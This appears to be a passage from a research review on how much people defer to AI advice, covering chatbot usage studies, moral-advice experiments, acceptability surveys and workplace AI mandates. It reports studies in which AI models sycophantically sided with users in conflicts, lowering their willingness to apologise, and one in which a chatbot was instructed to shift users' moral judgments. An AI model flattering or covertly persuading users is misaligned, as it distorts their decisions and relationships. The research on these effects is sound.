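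Delegating a task is much more common than asking what to do, but it often leaves the decision with the user. Someone who has ChatGPT make an email more formal still decides whether to send it. In Anthropic's project with outside researchers, a Stanford team found that over half of Claude conversations involved delegating consequential tasks, those that affect other people or are hard to undo. Yet people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted what Claude wrote. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) describes a similar division of labour among programmers, who typically decide what to do and let Claude decide how.

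OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) mainly compares ChatGPT use at work and outside it, although its title suggests that people are moving from questions to delegation. People are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside work, where "asking" remains the largest category. In the earlier study, "asking" instead rose to 52% of messages by late June 2025, while "doing" fell to 35%.

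### What the records leave out

A chat record normally ends when the user stops typing. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed a user's mind or who the user would have asked instead. In its guidance study, 22% of people mentioned other sources of support, such as friends or professionals, and the rest may have had such support without mentioning it.

Sharma and colleagues also rated each conversation separately. If someone asks Claude to settle one decision in each of fifty short conversations, every one could be rated mild even though the overall pattern would be severe.

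These studies also don't show whether people felt expected to consult the AI. A model could count remarks like "my manager wants me to run this past you", but neither Sharma and colleagues nor Chatterji and colleagues had a category for them. Even that count would miss anyone who felt pressured but didn't mention it.

Finally, one company's users can differ greatly from another's and from the public. About 40% of Claude conversations involve software development, while 4.2% of ChatGPT messages are about computer programming. Among ChatGPT users who gave their age, people aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages. Chatterji and colleagues also excluded deleted conversations, logged-out users and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. People have good reasons to take these precautions when they ask about something private, so the study may well undercount the most personal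 requests for advice.

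## How far does AI advice change what people decide?

About three-quarters of people who discuss a personal problem with a chatbot later say they followed its advice. In experiments on moral dilemmas, a chatbot's recommendation also shifts people's answers, though usually modestly and about as much as the same advice from a human. The recommendation often shifts answers just as much when it comes without reasons. This is the best experimental evidence that people sometimes defer to AI, but it rarely shows them giving up their own view altogether.

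### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have disagreed for years about whether people resist a machine's advice or prefer it. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that participants avoided an algorithm's advice even though it beat human predictions on average, a tendency that became known as algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in tasks with objective answers. Later researchers found aversion to be stronger in moral and subjective matters, but this aversion shows up more in what people say about an AI adviser than in what they do with its advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave 189 people in the UK identical advice, telling some that it came from ChatGPT and others that it came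 from a philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (58 against 51 on a 100-point scale), yet the advice had about the same effect on their answers whichever source was named.

### Advice about people's own lives

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute of whether people act on a chatbot's personal advice. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice.

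In the control group, 59.5% said the same, although the researchers hadn't told that chatbot to give advice. Much of the 75.6% may therefore reflect how easy the suggestions were to follow, or how readily people say yes to such a question. The trial also had no human advisers, so it can't show whether people follow a chatbot more often than they would follow a friend.

The 75.6% would also include anyone who had already decided to do what the chatbot recommended. Participants were more likely to follow advice they had found surprising, which suggests that not all of them were just doing what they had already planned. But the researchers didn't control how surprising the advice was, so something else about those conversations could explain the link.

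Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between the stakes of a piece of advice and whether people followed it. They used software to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. Participants with the most severe problems followed the advice least often, but 62% of them still did. Most of the issues were fairly minor, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions as large as Ruth's. People who discussed their careers followed the advice less often (65%) than those who discussed their health (73%).

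Younger participants and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. If this holds outside the trial, the groups that consult AI most are also the most likely to act on its advice. Doing so may not benefit them much, since at the follow-up, people who had received personal advice had no higher well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

Giving the model personal details about a participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern among 992 people who discussed relationships with an AI once a day for five days. One group's model had details from a questionnaire, another's had summaries of earlier conversations, and a third group's had neither. After the first conversation, participants in both personalised groups were less inclined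 to take the advice than those in the third group. The researchers suggest that a model can feel intrusive if it seems to know someone too early. But the second group's model had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so the instruction to personalise may have been enough to put people off.

Willingness to take the advice rose slightly each day in all three groups. The daily rise was 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which would add up to about a third of a standard deviation by the fifth day. Every group used a chatbot, so some of this rise may come from people getting used to the study. Participants also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the group whose model used the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model drawing on a bank of stored facts feels more like a machine, and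 so less like a substitute for a person. If the decline in comfort is real and lasts, people could come to depend more on AI simply because they ask others less.

### How long a shift lasts and whether people notice

A chatbot told to change people's moral judgments can do so for at least two weeks, according to Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They analysed results from 53 people, mostly young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong. On a nine-point scale, participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to lower any rating above the midpoint of five and raise any rating below it. They also talked with a neutral chatbot that avoided moral questions.

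| Chatbot's aim | Average rating before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make harsh judgments more lenient | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Make lenient judgments stricter | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| None (neutral chatbot) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The fall in harsh ratings was 0.83 standard deviations just after the conversation and 1.05 two weeks later. Psychologists usually call an effect of that size large, although here it is about half a point on a nine-point scale. Lenient ratings rose by more than a point, but that result comes from only 26 people.

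The data don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the effect grew over the two weeks, because the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant. Ratings of the acts in the neutral condition also fell by 0.17 points over the same period, the same amount as the harsh ratings.

Chance could also produce part of the original shift. Someone who gives an unusually high rating tends to give a lower one next time, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. The neutral condition mixes high and low ratings, whose changes could cancel out, so its stable average can't rule this out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled it out, but a larger study should check the result. Even if the result holds, the chatbot was trying to persuade people, which an ordinary chatbot may not do when someone asks for advice.

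Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That doesn't follow, because people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still find it no more convincing than a neutral one.

In an earlier experiment by Krügel and colleagues (2023), participants read ChatGPT's advice on versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several others. According to Venerina and colleagues, participants tended to follow the advice but underestimated its influence. If people commonly underestimate this influence outside experiments, surveys that ask them whether they follow AI advice will miss some of those who do.

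### When the AI takes the user's side

A chatbot can also influence a decision by agreeing with what the user already thinks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions on average 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a quarrel. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of them. Some of these models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and Anthropic reports that its newer models are less sycophantic about relationships.

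Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people. In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 Americans each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version felt about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise try to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts, where willingness to make amends was 28% and 21% lower.

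Every group in these comparisons received a reply, so the figures don't show how far sycophancy moved people from where they started. The other chatbot may have caused some of the gap by making people more willing to apologise. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, but didn't check whether anyone later apologised. Still, the chatbot's stance clearly made a difference in conflicts that mattered to the participants.

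The 2025 preprint of the paper offers a possible explanation. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which gives users less reason to reconsider.

A user can mistake her own judgment for an independent opinion when a chatbot repeats it back to her. In one of the two experiments with imagined conflicts, sycophancy had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was more objective. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbots more and were more willing to use them again. If Ruth already wanted to refuse the job and a chatbot agreed with her, she might skip the call to her former colleague, who could have disagreed.

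### Questions with a right answer

When a question has a right answer, researchers can see whether people accept an AI's mistakes. Shaw and Nave, who coined the term "cognitive surrender", ran three experiments with 1,372 people using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The original test uses puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five, so anyone who accepts "ten cents" from a chatbot has probably not checked the sum.

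According to Wharton Executive Education, Shaw and Nave argue that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Puzzles alone can't establish that, because a participant has little to lose by copying a wrong answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle, and may reasonably skip the sum if chatbots usually get such puzzles right. Ruth has better reasons to think for herself, since she knows more about her children than a chatbot does and will have to live with the result.

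Warning people to question AI advice doesn't seem to help much. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports an experiment in which psychologists told some participants to question every piece of advice from an AI that made mistakes. The instruction hardly changed how those participants used the advice.

Personalisation doesn't seem to make people less careful, at least when a mistake is easy to spot. Akbulut and colleagues ended a five-day study by asking participants to judge an AI's suggestions for new uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. Participants who had used a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did.

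### Reasons, source or recommendation

Ruth may defer to a chatbot because she thinks chatbots know a lot about jobs, or simply because it recommended refusing and she saw nothing wrong in the reply. Researchers can tell whether people are responding to the source, the recommendation or the reasons by keeping the recommendation the same and changing the adviser or the reasons.

Whether advice comes from a person or an AI makes little difference, as in the comparison between ChatGPT and the philosopher. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. The label had no significant effect on how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants judged justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by AI models. They could often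 tell which were which, but did not agree more with either kind overall.

An adviser's record seems to matter just as little. Landes and colleagues asked 490 people about dilemmas such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, as promised, or to a stranger online for $300. Participants then asked a chatbot about other problems. The researchers had set it up to give either useful or useless advice. The useless version told one person, who had asked about lazy teammates, to try interpretive dance and buy potted plants. Participants rated this version far less trustworthy than the useful one. But when it later gave sensible-looking advice about the original dilemma, they changed their answers about as much as those who had used the useful version. The average change was 18.5 points on a 100-point scale.

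The reasons in the advice may have persuaded them. To test this, Landes and colleagues ran another experiment with 663 people, in which the chatbot always recommended the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for it, and another read only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if they sell for only $200.

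Advice with sensible reasons was no more persuasive than the recommendation alone. Across those two groups, the average answer moved about 8 points towards the selfish option. Advice with absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer to it if it does.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that people followed advice without reasons as readily as advice with them, whether they thought it came from a chatbot or a human moral adviser. The later version, *Justification optional*, reports 1,269 participants. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice of any kind gives people an easy way out of a dilemma, and that chatbots add to the problem by making advice so readily available. On this view, people could defer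 to AI more and more without trusting it more than they trust other people.

These experiments are good evidence that a recommendation can sway people without an argument, but weaker evidence that it replaces their own judgment. Landes and colleagues count giving the advice considerable weight as deference, even if people weigh other reasons too. In their last experiment, the average answer fell from 25 to 17 on a scale from 50 (fully altruistic) to −50 (fully selfish), so participants still leaned towards keeping the promise to the uncle. The neutral summary also mentioned the $300 offer, which may have been reason enough for some people. A study of this size could also have missed a small advantage for sensible reasons.

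Venerina and colleagues, who work at the Russian bank Sberbank, found that an AI's reasons did affect how much people conformed to it. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas similar to the trolley problem. One group answered alone. Another answered on a video call after hearing actors, posing as fellow participants, unanimously give answers that most people would reject. Two more groups heard the same answers from a robotic voice they believed was an AI, one group with brief philosophical justifications and the other without. According to the paper, people conformed to the AI 0.8 standard deviations more when it gave reasons than when it didn't. With reasons, they conformed to it about as much as to the actors.

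The paper counts people as conforming when their answers are close to a set of "predicted" responses, which it says come from the group that answered alone. But people who gave the same answers as that group would have been resisting the AI. The result stands if the researchers really measured closeness to the scripted answers, but the paper doesn't make clear whether they did. Until it does, the findings of Landes and Krügel deserve more weight.

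The study's comparison of spoken and written answers avoids this problem. Participants answered aloud and also wrote down an answer privately. Among those who heard the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% among those who heard the AI give reasons and 0.8% among those who heard it give none. Participants often went along with a human group in public while privately disagreeing, but they hardly ever did so with an AI. One participant asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me". A chatbot can't shame anyone for ignoring it, so any pressure people feel to follow its advice will have to come from other people.

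## What do people think it is acceptable to ask AI to decide?

Americans generally accept using AI to order groceries or pick news and entertainment. They are lukewarm about following its relationship advice without talking to anyone else, and most reject citing it as the reason for a breakup. In matters of taste, people have tended to want a machine's advice about what works well and a person's advice about what they will enjoy, but their choices don't always fit that pattern. Some evidence suggests that people find turning to a chatbot more acceptable after using one for several days.

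### Ratings of a hundred uses

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans to judge 100 ways of using or treating AI. The sample resembled the US population in sex, age and political affiliation. Half of the items concerned personal life, and half concerned organisations such as employers, courts and hospitals. Each participant judged 12 items picked at random from one of these halves, so about 70 people judged each item.

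Participants first said how much experience they had of each practice. They then ticked any of five descriptions that applied: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Last, they rated how acceptable the practice was from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), with 4 as neutral. Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide about launching nuclear bombs to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant. The table shows some of the personal uses in which AI gives advice or makes a decision.

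| What the person does | Acceptability (1–7) | Saw a benefit | Called it risky | Called it unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has AI manage and order groceries | 5.74 | 80% | 16% | 6% |
| Relies on AI to choose all their news and entertainment | 4.86 | 56% | 35% | 22% |
| Uses AI to decide where to live and which home to buy | 4.36 | 51% | 60% | 21% |
| Relies on AI for emotional support in a crisis | 4.25 | 62% | 37% | 58% |
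| Uses AI to help resolve personal conflicts | 3.79 | 46% | 34% | 31% |
| Asks AI for relationship advice and follows it without consulting a human | 3.52 | 22% | 75% | 47% |
| Relies on AI to choose a career path and make major life decisions | 3.29 | 26% | 74% | 40% |
| Relies on AI for medical advice without asking a professional | 2.98 | 23% | 88% | 23% |
| Relies on AI to decide which friends to keep | 2.21 | 11% | 64% | 80% |
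| Relies on AI to decide how to vote | 2.11 | 20% | 67% | 41% |
| Justifies personal decisions by citing AI advice | 2.08 | 5% | 34% | 67% |

The example for the last item was "I'm breaking up with you because my AI recommended it". Participants found this barely more acceptable than a romantic relationship with a robot (1.89).

Most of these items describe someone who relies on AI to make the choice or who asks nobody else, so the ratings are better evidence of what people think about deferring to AI than about consulting it. No item quite describes consulting a chatbot, as Ruth did at first. The closest is using AI to help resolve conflicts, which scored just below neutral.

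People also disagree a good deal. Differences between the uses explained only 37% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between participants and from chance. An average of 3.52 for following relationship advice could mean that most people mildly disapprove, or that some object strongly while others see no problem. Disagreement about the breakup item is more limited, since its average of 2.08 means that at most 27% of participants rated it 5 or higher.

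### What makes a use acceptable

Eriksson and colleagues could accurately predict the average rating of a use from the five descriptions alone. They fitted a statistical model to 99 of the uses, predicted the remaining one's rating, and repeated this for every use. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average ratings. When the model included only risk and benefit, the figure fell to 69.6%, so people seem to care about more than whether a use does good or harm.

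Perceived benefit affected ratings of personal uses the most. The model predicts a rating 2.7 points higher for a use that everybody considers beneficial than for an otherwise identical use that nobody does. Unnaturalness can lower a rating by up to 1.6 points, dishonesty by 1.2 and risk by 1.0. Reduced accountability made almost no difference to ratings of personal uses, but it lowered ratings of organisations' uses by up to one point.

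The 91.4% figure probably overstates how much of the variation the model explains. Participants ticked the descriptions shortly before they rated the same items, so someone who disliked a use might tick "risky" to match. When the researchers recalculated the descriptions so that people who accepted a use and people who rejected it counted equally, the model explained 46.6% of the variation, which is still a lot for a model based on five tick-boxes.

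Of those who judged the breakup item, 81% said that citing AI reduces accountability, the highest share for any of the 100 uses. But in the model, the low rating comes mainly from the lack of benefit and from unnaturalness. Some participants may also have objected mostly to such a cruel way of breaking up, rather than to citing an AI. People might mind less if Ruth told the firm that a chatbot had advised her against the job.

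Participants rated the acceptability of following an AI's relationship advice at 3.52, higher than the model would predict. The model's weights imply a rating of about 2.7, because so many participants called the practice risky and so few saw a benefit.

The 1.4-point gap between following AI advice and citing it gives people a reason not to mention the AI. Someone who leaves her boyfriend because a chatbot told her to would do better to present the decision as her own, and her friends would then see less deference to AI than there is.

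These ratings record what participants themselves find acceptable, so they don't directly measure an injunctive norm. They also concern only what people may do. Participants found it acceptable to order groceries through AI, but none of the 100 items described someone who decides without AI, so the ratings don't show whether participants would criticise someone who writes her own shopping list.

### Advice about taste

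People may accept that others use AI for shopping or entertainment without wanting its advice themselves. *Artificial Intelligence in Utilitarian vs. Hedonic Contexts* (Longoni and Cian, 2022) reports experiments, run before ChatGPT existed, in which people preferred an AI's recommendation when they cared about a product's practical qualities and a person's when they cared about the pleasure it would give. Longoni and Cian call this the "word-of-machine" effect.

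*When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them* (Weingarden, 2020) describes an experiment in which participants imagined buying a winter coat and rated how much they cared about practical attributes, such as breathability, and sensory ones, such as the type of fabric. The more they cared about practical attributes, the more they preferred help from an AI, whereas greater concern for sensory attributes went with a stronger preference for help from a person. Longoni and Cian attribute this to a widespread belief that AI is better than people at judging practical qualities and worse at judging sensory ones. Darden, the business school where Cian teaches, notes that this belief isn't necessarily correct.

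People who wanted a recommendation matched to their own unique preferences chose a human adviser even for practical purposes. This may have changed since, because a chatbot can ask someone what she likes and why, which most recommendation software of 2020 couldn't do. People didn't resist AI when it assisted a human adviser instead of replacing one.

Whether a machine can judge someone's taste is partly a factual question. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *You Know What You Will Like*, using MovieLens, a website that recommends films. The site asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen, and in 551 cases the member rated the film at least a day later. Members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with their eventual ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers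 trained on up to 33 million ratings.

The recommenders came closer to the members' accuracy at predicting which of two films a member would like more. Members were right 72% of the time and the trained recommenders 64% to 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. On old films with many ratings, the recommenders did as well as the members or better. The 551 cases are also only 2% of the forecasts members made, and people mostly rate films they chose to watch. Still, the results suggest that people usually have information about their own taste that a recommender lacks, such as how they felt about the trailer.

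Chen and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Yeomans and co-authors in which a recommender system outperformed friends and family at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. Someone choosing a film may therefore have good reason to ask a machine instead of a friend, but less reason to let it overrule her own judgment.

Knowing that a machine made something doesn't necessarily put people off, even when they want it only for pleasure. *Creative destruction* (2026) reports on an experimental market in which consumers preferred games made by AI to games made by people, and telling them how much humans had been involved didn't change their demand. This is evidence about products rather than advice, since someone can enjoy a game made by AI without letting an AI choose it for them. But if people objected to machines in all matters of pleasure, the objection should have shown up here.

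Shoppers still say they value other people's opinions more than an AI's. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants ranked three sources by how much each had helped them decide about a product. User reviews had an average rank of 1.33 (1 is most helpful), ahead of product descriptions (2.31) and AI summaries (2.36). These rankings show what people think influenced them, and people may misjudge that, as participants did in Krügel's trolley experiment.

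People shopping for clothes often start without a settled preference. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI shopping agents should help people form preferences instead of just asking for them. In its simulated sweater purchase, participants answered questions about ten features, such as the collar, neckline and colour. They could also reply that they weren't sure and wanted to see examples. If they then named a preference, the researchers took this as evidence that they had formed one.

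An agent that picks the examples a shopper sees could influence which preference she forms, and she would probably think of it as her own taste. This is hard to call deference, because she had no earlier view for the AI to replace.

*The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) argues that people make less distinctive and less diverse choices when they use agents built on language models. The researchers had an agent recommend one item from a list. In some versions, the agent first read a description of the person's personality or a list of their past choices. If millions of people take advice from the same few models, their tastes could converge without anyone trying to fit in.

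A full social norm seems unlikely for choosing what to watch, since nobody else has much at stake in whether a person asks a chatbot. Machine guidance has already become common in entertainment without such a norm. Chen and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that Netflix's recommender influenced about 80% of the hours people streamed, yet few people would say that viewers ought to follow its recommendations.

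### Five days of relationship advice

Using AI may make people more accepting of it. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, people with more experience of a personal use of AI tended to find that use more acceptable, with a typical correlation of 0.34. The researchers suggest that people take up the uses they find acceptable, and that experience then makes those uses more acceptable to them. But the first effect alone could explain the correlation.

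Akbulut and colleagues followed the same 992 people through a five-day study of relationship advice. Each day, participants talked with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about a set topic, such as their boundaries with someone in their life or a difficult conversation they needed to have. Two groups had personalised chatbots, and the third had a plain one that remembered nothing from day to day.

Before the first conversation and after the last, participants said how comfortable they were with four statements about what it is acceptable for people to do with AI. Agreement rose for all four:

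| It is acceptable for people to... | Average rise |
|---|---|
| seek advice or recommendations from AI | 0.17 |
| seek emotional support and care from AI | 0.447 |
| have friendships with AI | 0.468 |
| share intimate information about themselves with AI | 0.744 |

Participants probably answered on a scale from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable), which the study used for its other questions about comfort. If so, comfort with advice rose by less than 3% of the scale's range, and the largest rise was about 12%. Comfort with advice may have risen least because most participants already found it acceptable.

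The main weakness of this result is that all three groups used a chatbot. Without a group that spent the five days doing something else, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from using the chatbot. Some participants may have answered differently the second time because they had thought about the question in between, or because they had guessed what the researchers were looking for. Nearly a tenth of participants dropped out, perhaps including those who liked the chatbot least.

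The comparison between the groups is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot. Personalisation made people less accepting of asking AI for advice than they would have been with the plain chatbot. Adjusting for initial answers, acceptance ended 0.22 points lower than in the plain-chatbot group among participants whose chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations, and 0.15 points lower among those whose chatbot had questionnaire details. If the groups were about the same size and had similar initial acceptance, acceptance rose by roughly 0.3 points with the plain chatbot, 0.14 with the questionnaire and 0.07 with the summaries.

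These results are fairly weak evidence that a few conversations can affect what people call acceptable, and that the effect depends on the kind of chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis in advance and didn't correct for the number of tests they ran. The questionnaire result fell short of statistical significance when they analysed the statements together. Personalisation made no clear difference to whether participants accepted friendships with AI or sharing intimate information with it.

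People's approval of AI advice can also differ from their use of it. In the closing task about uses for a household object, the group whose chatbot had summaries of earlier conversations copied more of an AI's ten workable suggestions than the plain-chatbot group did, by about half a suggestion. Yet the group with summaries had ended up less approving of asking AI for advice.

Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants how comfortable they would be asking various advisers about personal issues. After five days, people who had used the plain chatbot were most comfortable asking the chatbot. They were less comfortable asking friends (by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale), experts such as therapists (0.66 points) and acquaintances (1.26 points), after adjustment for their first answers. The gap for experts was 0.3 points smaller among people whose chatbot had questionnaire details.

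These gaps are hard to interpret because the wording of the question changed during the study. It first asked about AI chatbots, with ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, and later about the chatbot participants had just been using. People may be more at ease with a chatbot they have talked to all week than with chatbots in general. Feeling comfortable with an adviser is also different from preferring it. Participants may have felt at ease with the chatbot simply because it couldn't think less of them. In the Elon survey, far more companion users said they preferred talking with friends or family than said they preferred talking with AI.

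In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest that habits people form with chatbots may carry over into how they treat one another, an effect they call "norm leakage". Chatbots answer at once, do as they are told and ask for nothing in return, so people who use them a lot might lose patience with friends who don't. Gu and colleagues cite early experiments in which people judged others more harshly or cooperated less. These effects were short-term, and the evidence from longer studies is preliminary. If the hypothesis is right, asking a friend for advice could start to feel like too much trouble, even to people who still think it is better.

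## Is consulting AI becoming an obligation at work?

At some companies, most of them in technology, employees who don't use AI now risk a worse review, a missed promotion or dismissal. Surveys suggest that most American workers are not formally required to use it. Employers' rules concern using AI and rarely require anyone to accept its judgment. The best evidence that people are blamed for rejecting an AI's judgment comes from medicine, where mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who missed something that an AI had found.

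### What employers have ordered

In March 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, sent his staff a memo titled "Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify". He published it in April because, he wrote, someone was leaking it. The memo applies to executives too and requires every project to use AI at the prototype stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO*. BetaKit's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke tells employees to prove AI can't do the job* reports that teams that want more staff or resources must first show that AI can't do the work. Managers therefore have to justify hiring a person but not giving the work to AI.

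Lütke also said that Shopify would add questions about AI to its performance and peer reviews (Fortune, 2025). The peer reviews could matter more for a social norm than the order itself. An employee who knows that her colleagues will assess her use of AI has reason to think that both they and her boss expect her to use it.

Microsoft followed in mid-2025. Julia Liuson, who headed the division behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, told staff that "using AI is no longer optional" and urged managers to consider AI use in evaluations, according to ITPro's *If you thought RTO battles were bad*. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase went further and dismissed engineers who hadn't adopted AI tools, as He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

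By early 2026, several more companies had linked AI use to employees' careers. Most of the details below come from the Wall Street Journal report *Tech firms aren’t just encouraging workers to use AI. They’re enforcing It*, which the Hindustan Times carried. Some of the details come from leaked messages or unnamed employees.

| Company | What AI use can affect | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify | Reviews and requests for staff | Questions about AI in performance and peer reviews |
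| Microsoft | Reviews | Managers ask employees to quantify their use |
| Google | Some software engineers' reviews | Managers may consider AI use but don't have to |
| Meta | Reviews, according to unnamed sources | The company says it considers impact, not usage |
| Amazon Web Services | Promotion, according to an unnamed source | Managers see a dashboard of engineers' use |
| Accenture | Promotion of senior staff | A leaked email refers to "regular adoption" |
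| Salesforce | Reviews, indirectly | No set target, but the company tracks use and links it to performance |
| Conductor | Reviews and hiring | Every employee gets an AI competency score from one to five |

A Meta spokesperson told IT Brew that reviews depend on the "impact generated by these tools" (*Most companies are requiring employees to use AI*, 2026). If so, an engineer who did equally good work without AI should in theory lose nothing, but managers who can see how much AI she uses may find that hard to ignore.

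Salesforce tends to let employees try tools and makes one compulsory only after enough people are using it. Employees there can now request paid time off only through an AI agent, which helps explain an executive's claim that "basically 100%" of them use AI. That figure is very weak evidence that employees ask AI for advice.

These companies are also unusual because many of them sell AI. Brian Elliott, who advises companies on the future of work, points out that they will struggle to sell tools their own staff can't use well.

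### How many employees feel required to use AI

Estimates of how many people must use AI at work range from 6% to three-quarters, largely because the surveys measure different things. IT Brew cites a September 2025 survey in which 58% of 1,295 companies required a certain number of employees to use AI. A company could be in that 58% even if its rule covered only one team. Founder Reports surveyed 2,078 American workers for *AI in the Workplace Statistics for 2026*, and only 6% said they had to use AI, while 2% said they weren't allowed to.

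Expectations are more common than requirements. In a June 2025 survey of 1,047 full-time professionals by the hiring platform Howdy, three-quarters said they were expected to use AI, according to Macao News' *A sixth of US workers pretend to use AI to keep their bosses happy*. "Expected" could cover anything from a written policy to an enthusiastic boss. Even in technology, only 42% of workers said their direct manager expected them to use AI day to day in an October 2025 survey by Section, an AI consulting firm, up from 32% eight months earlier.

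The 6% figure is probably the best guide to formal requirements, but it may be too high. In the same survey, 89% of workers had used AI for work, while Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 53% of American employees use it at least a few times a year. The questions differ, but the gap suggests that the Founder Reports sample included too many AI users.

Many employers have also given their staff little guidance. In August 2026, 26% of employees told Gallup their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. When Pew Research Center (2025) asked workers in October 2024, half said their employer neither encouraged nor discouraged using chatbots.

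The Howdy survey also suggests that some people use AI to satisfy others. About 22% felt pressured to use it in ways that made them uneasy, and 16% sometimes pretended to use it, according to the BetaNews article *Some employees feel so pressured to use AI, they're pretending they are*. People who pretend must expect to gain something from appearing to use AI, or to lose something if they don't, whether the pressure comes from a rule or from colleagues.

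Their fears may be realistic. In a survey reported by Fortune (2026), 60% of executives said they were considering cutting employees who refuse to adopt AI. Considering a dismissal is much easier than carrying it out, so very few people may have actually lost a job this way.

### From using AI to accepting its work

If an employer tells workers to ask a chatbot before every important decision, they can comply by asking and then ignoring the answer. Such an order requires them to consult the chatbot but not to defer to it, and it may achieve little beyond the consultation itself. Joshua Brown, a security executive interviewed by IT Brew, said he wouldn't know what a demand for 40 hours of AI use a month meant.

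The way a company measures AI use can bring consulting AI closer to deferring to it. Meta's system can track how many lines of code an engineer wrote with AI. An engineer who asks for code, finds it poor and writes her own has consulted the AI, but her count of AI-assisted lines doesn't rise. If managers rewarded that number, they would be rewarding people for accepting what the AI produced.

An output target can have a similar effect without mentioning AI's judgment. He et al. followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before the company adopts it.

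The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, adjusting for changes in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by only about 10% at the date of the mandate. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising as the developer used it more. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

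AI doesn't account for all of that doubling. In He and colleagues' main estimate, adopting and using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects, one of which was not statistically significant. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so busy or ambitious people may have used it more.

Many developers started using AI in the months after the order, so the small change in June 2025 doesn't mean that the order failed. But the data can't show whether they started because of the order, because the tools had improved or because people around them were using AI. Of the 564 developers in the main analysis, 113 never appeared in the logs as AI users. Some of them may have left before the order, so it would be wrong to count them all as refusing.

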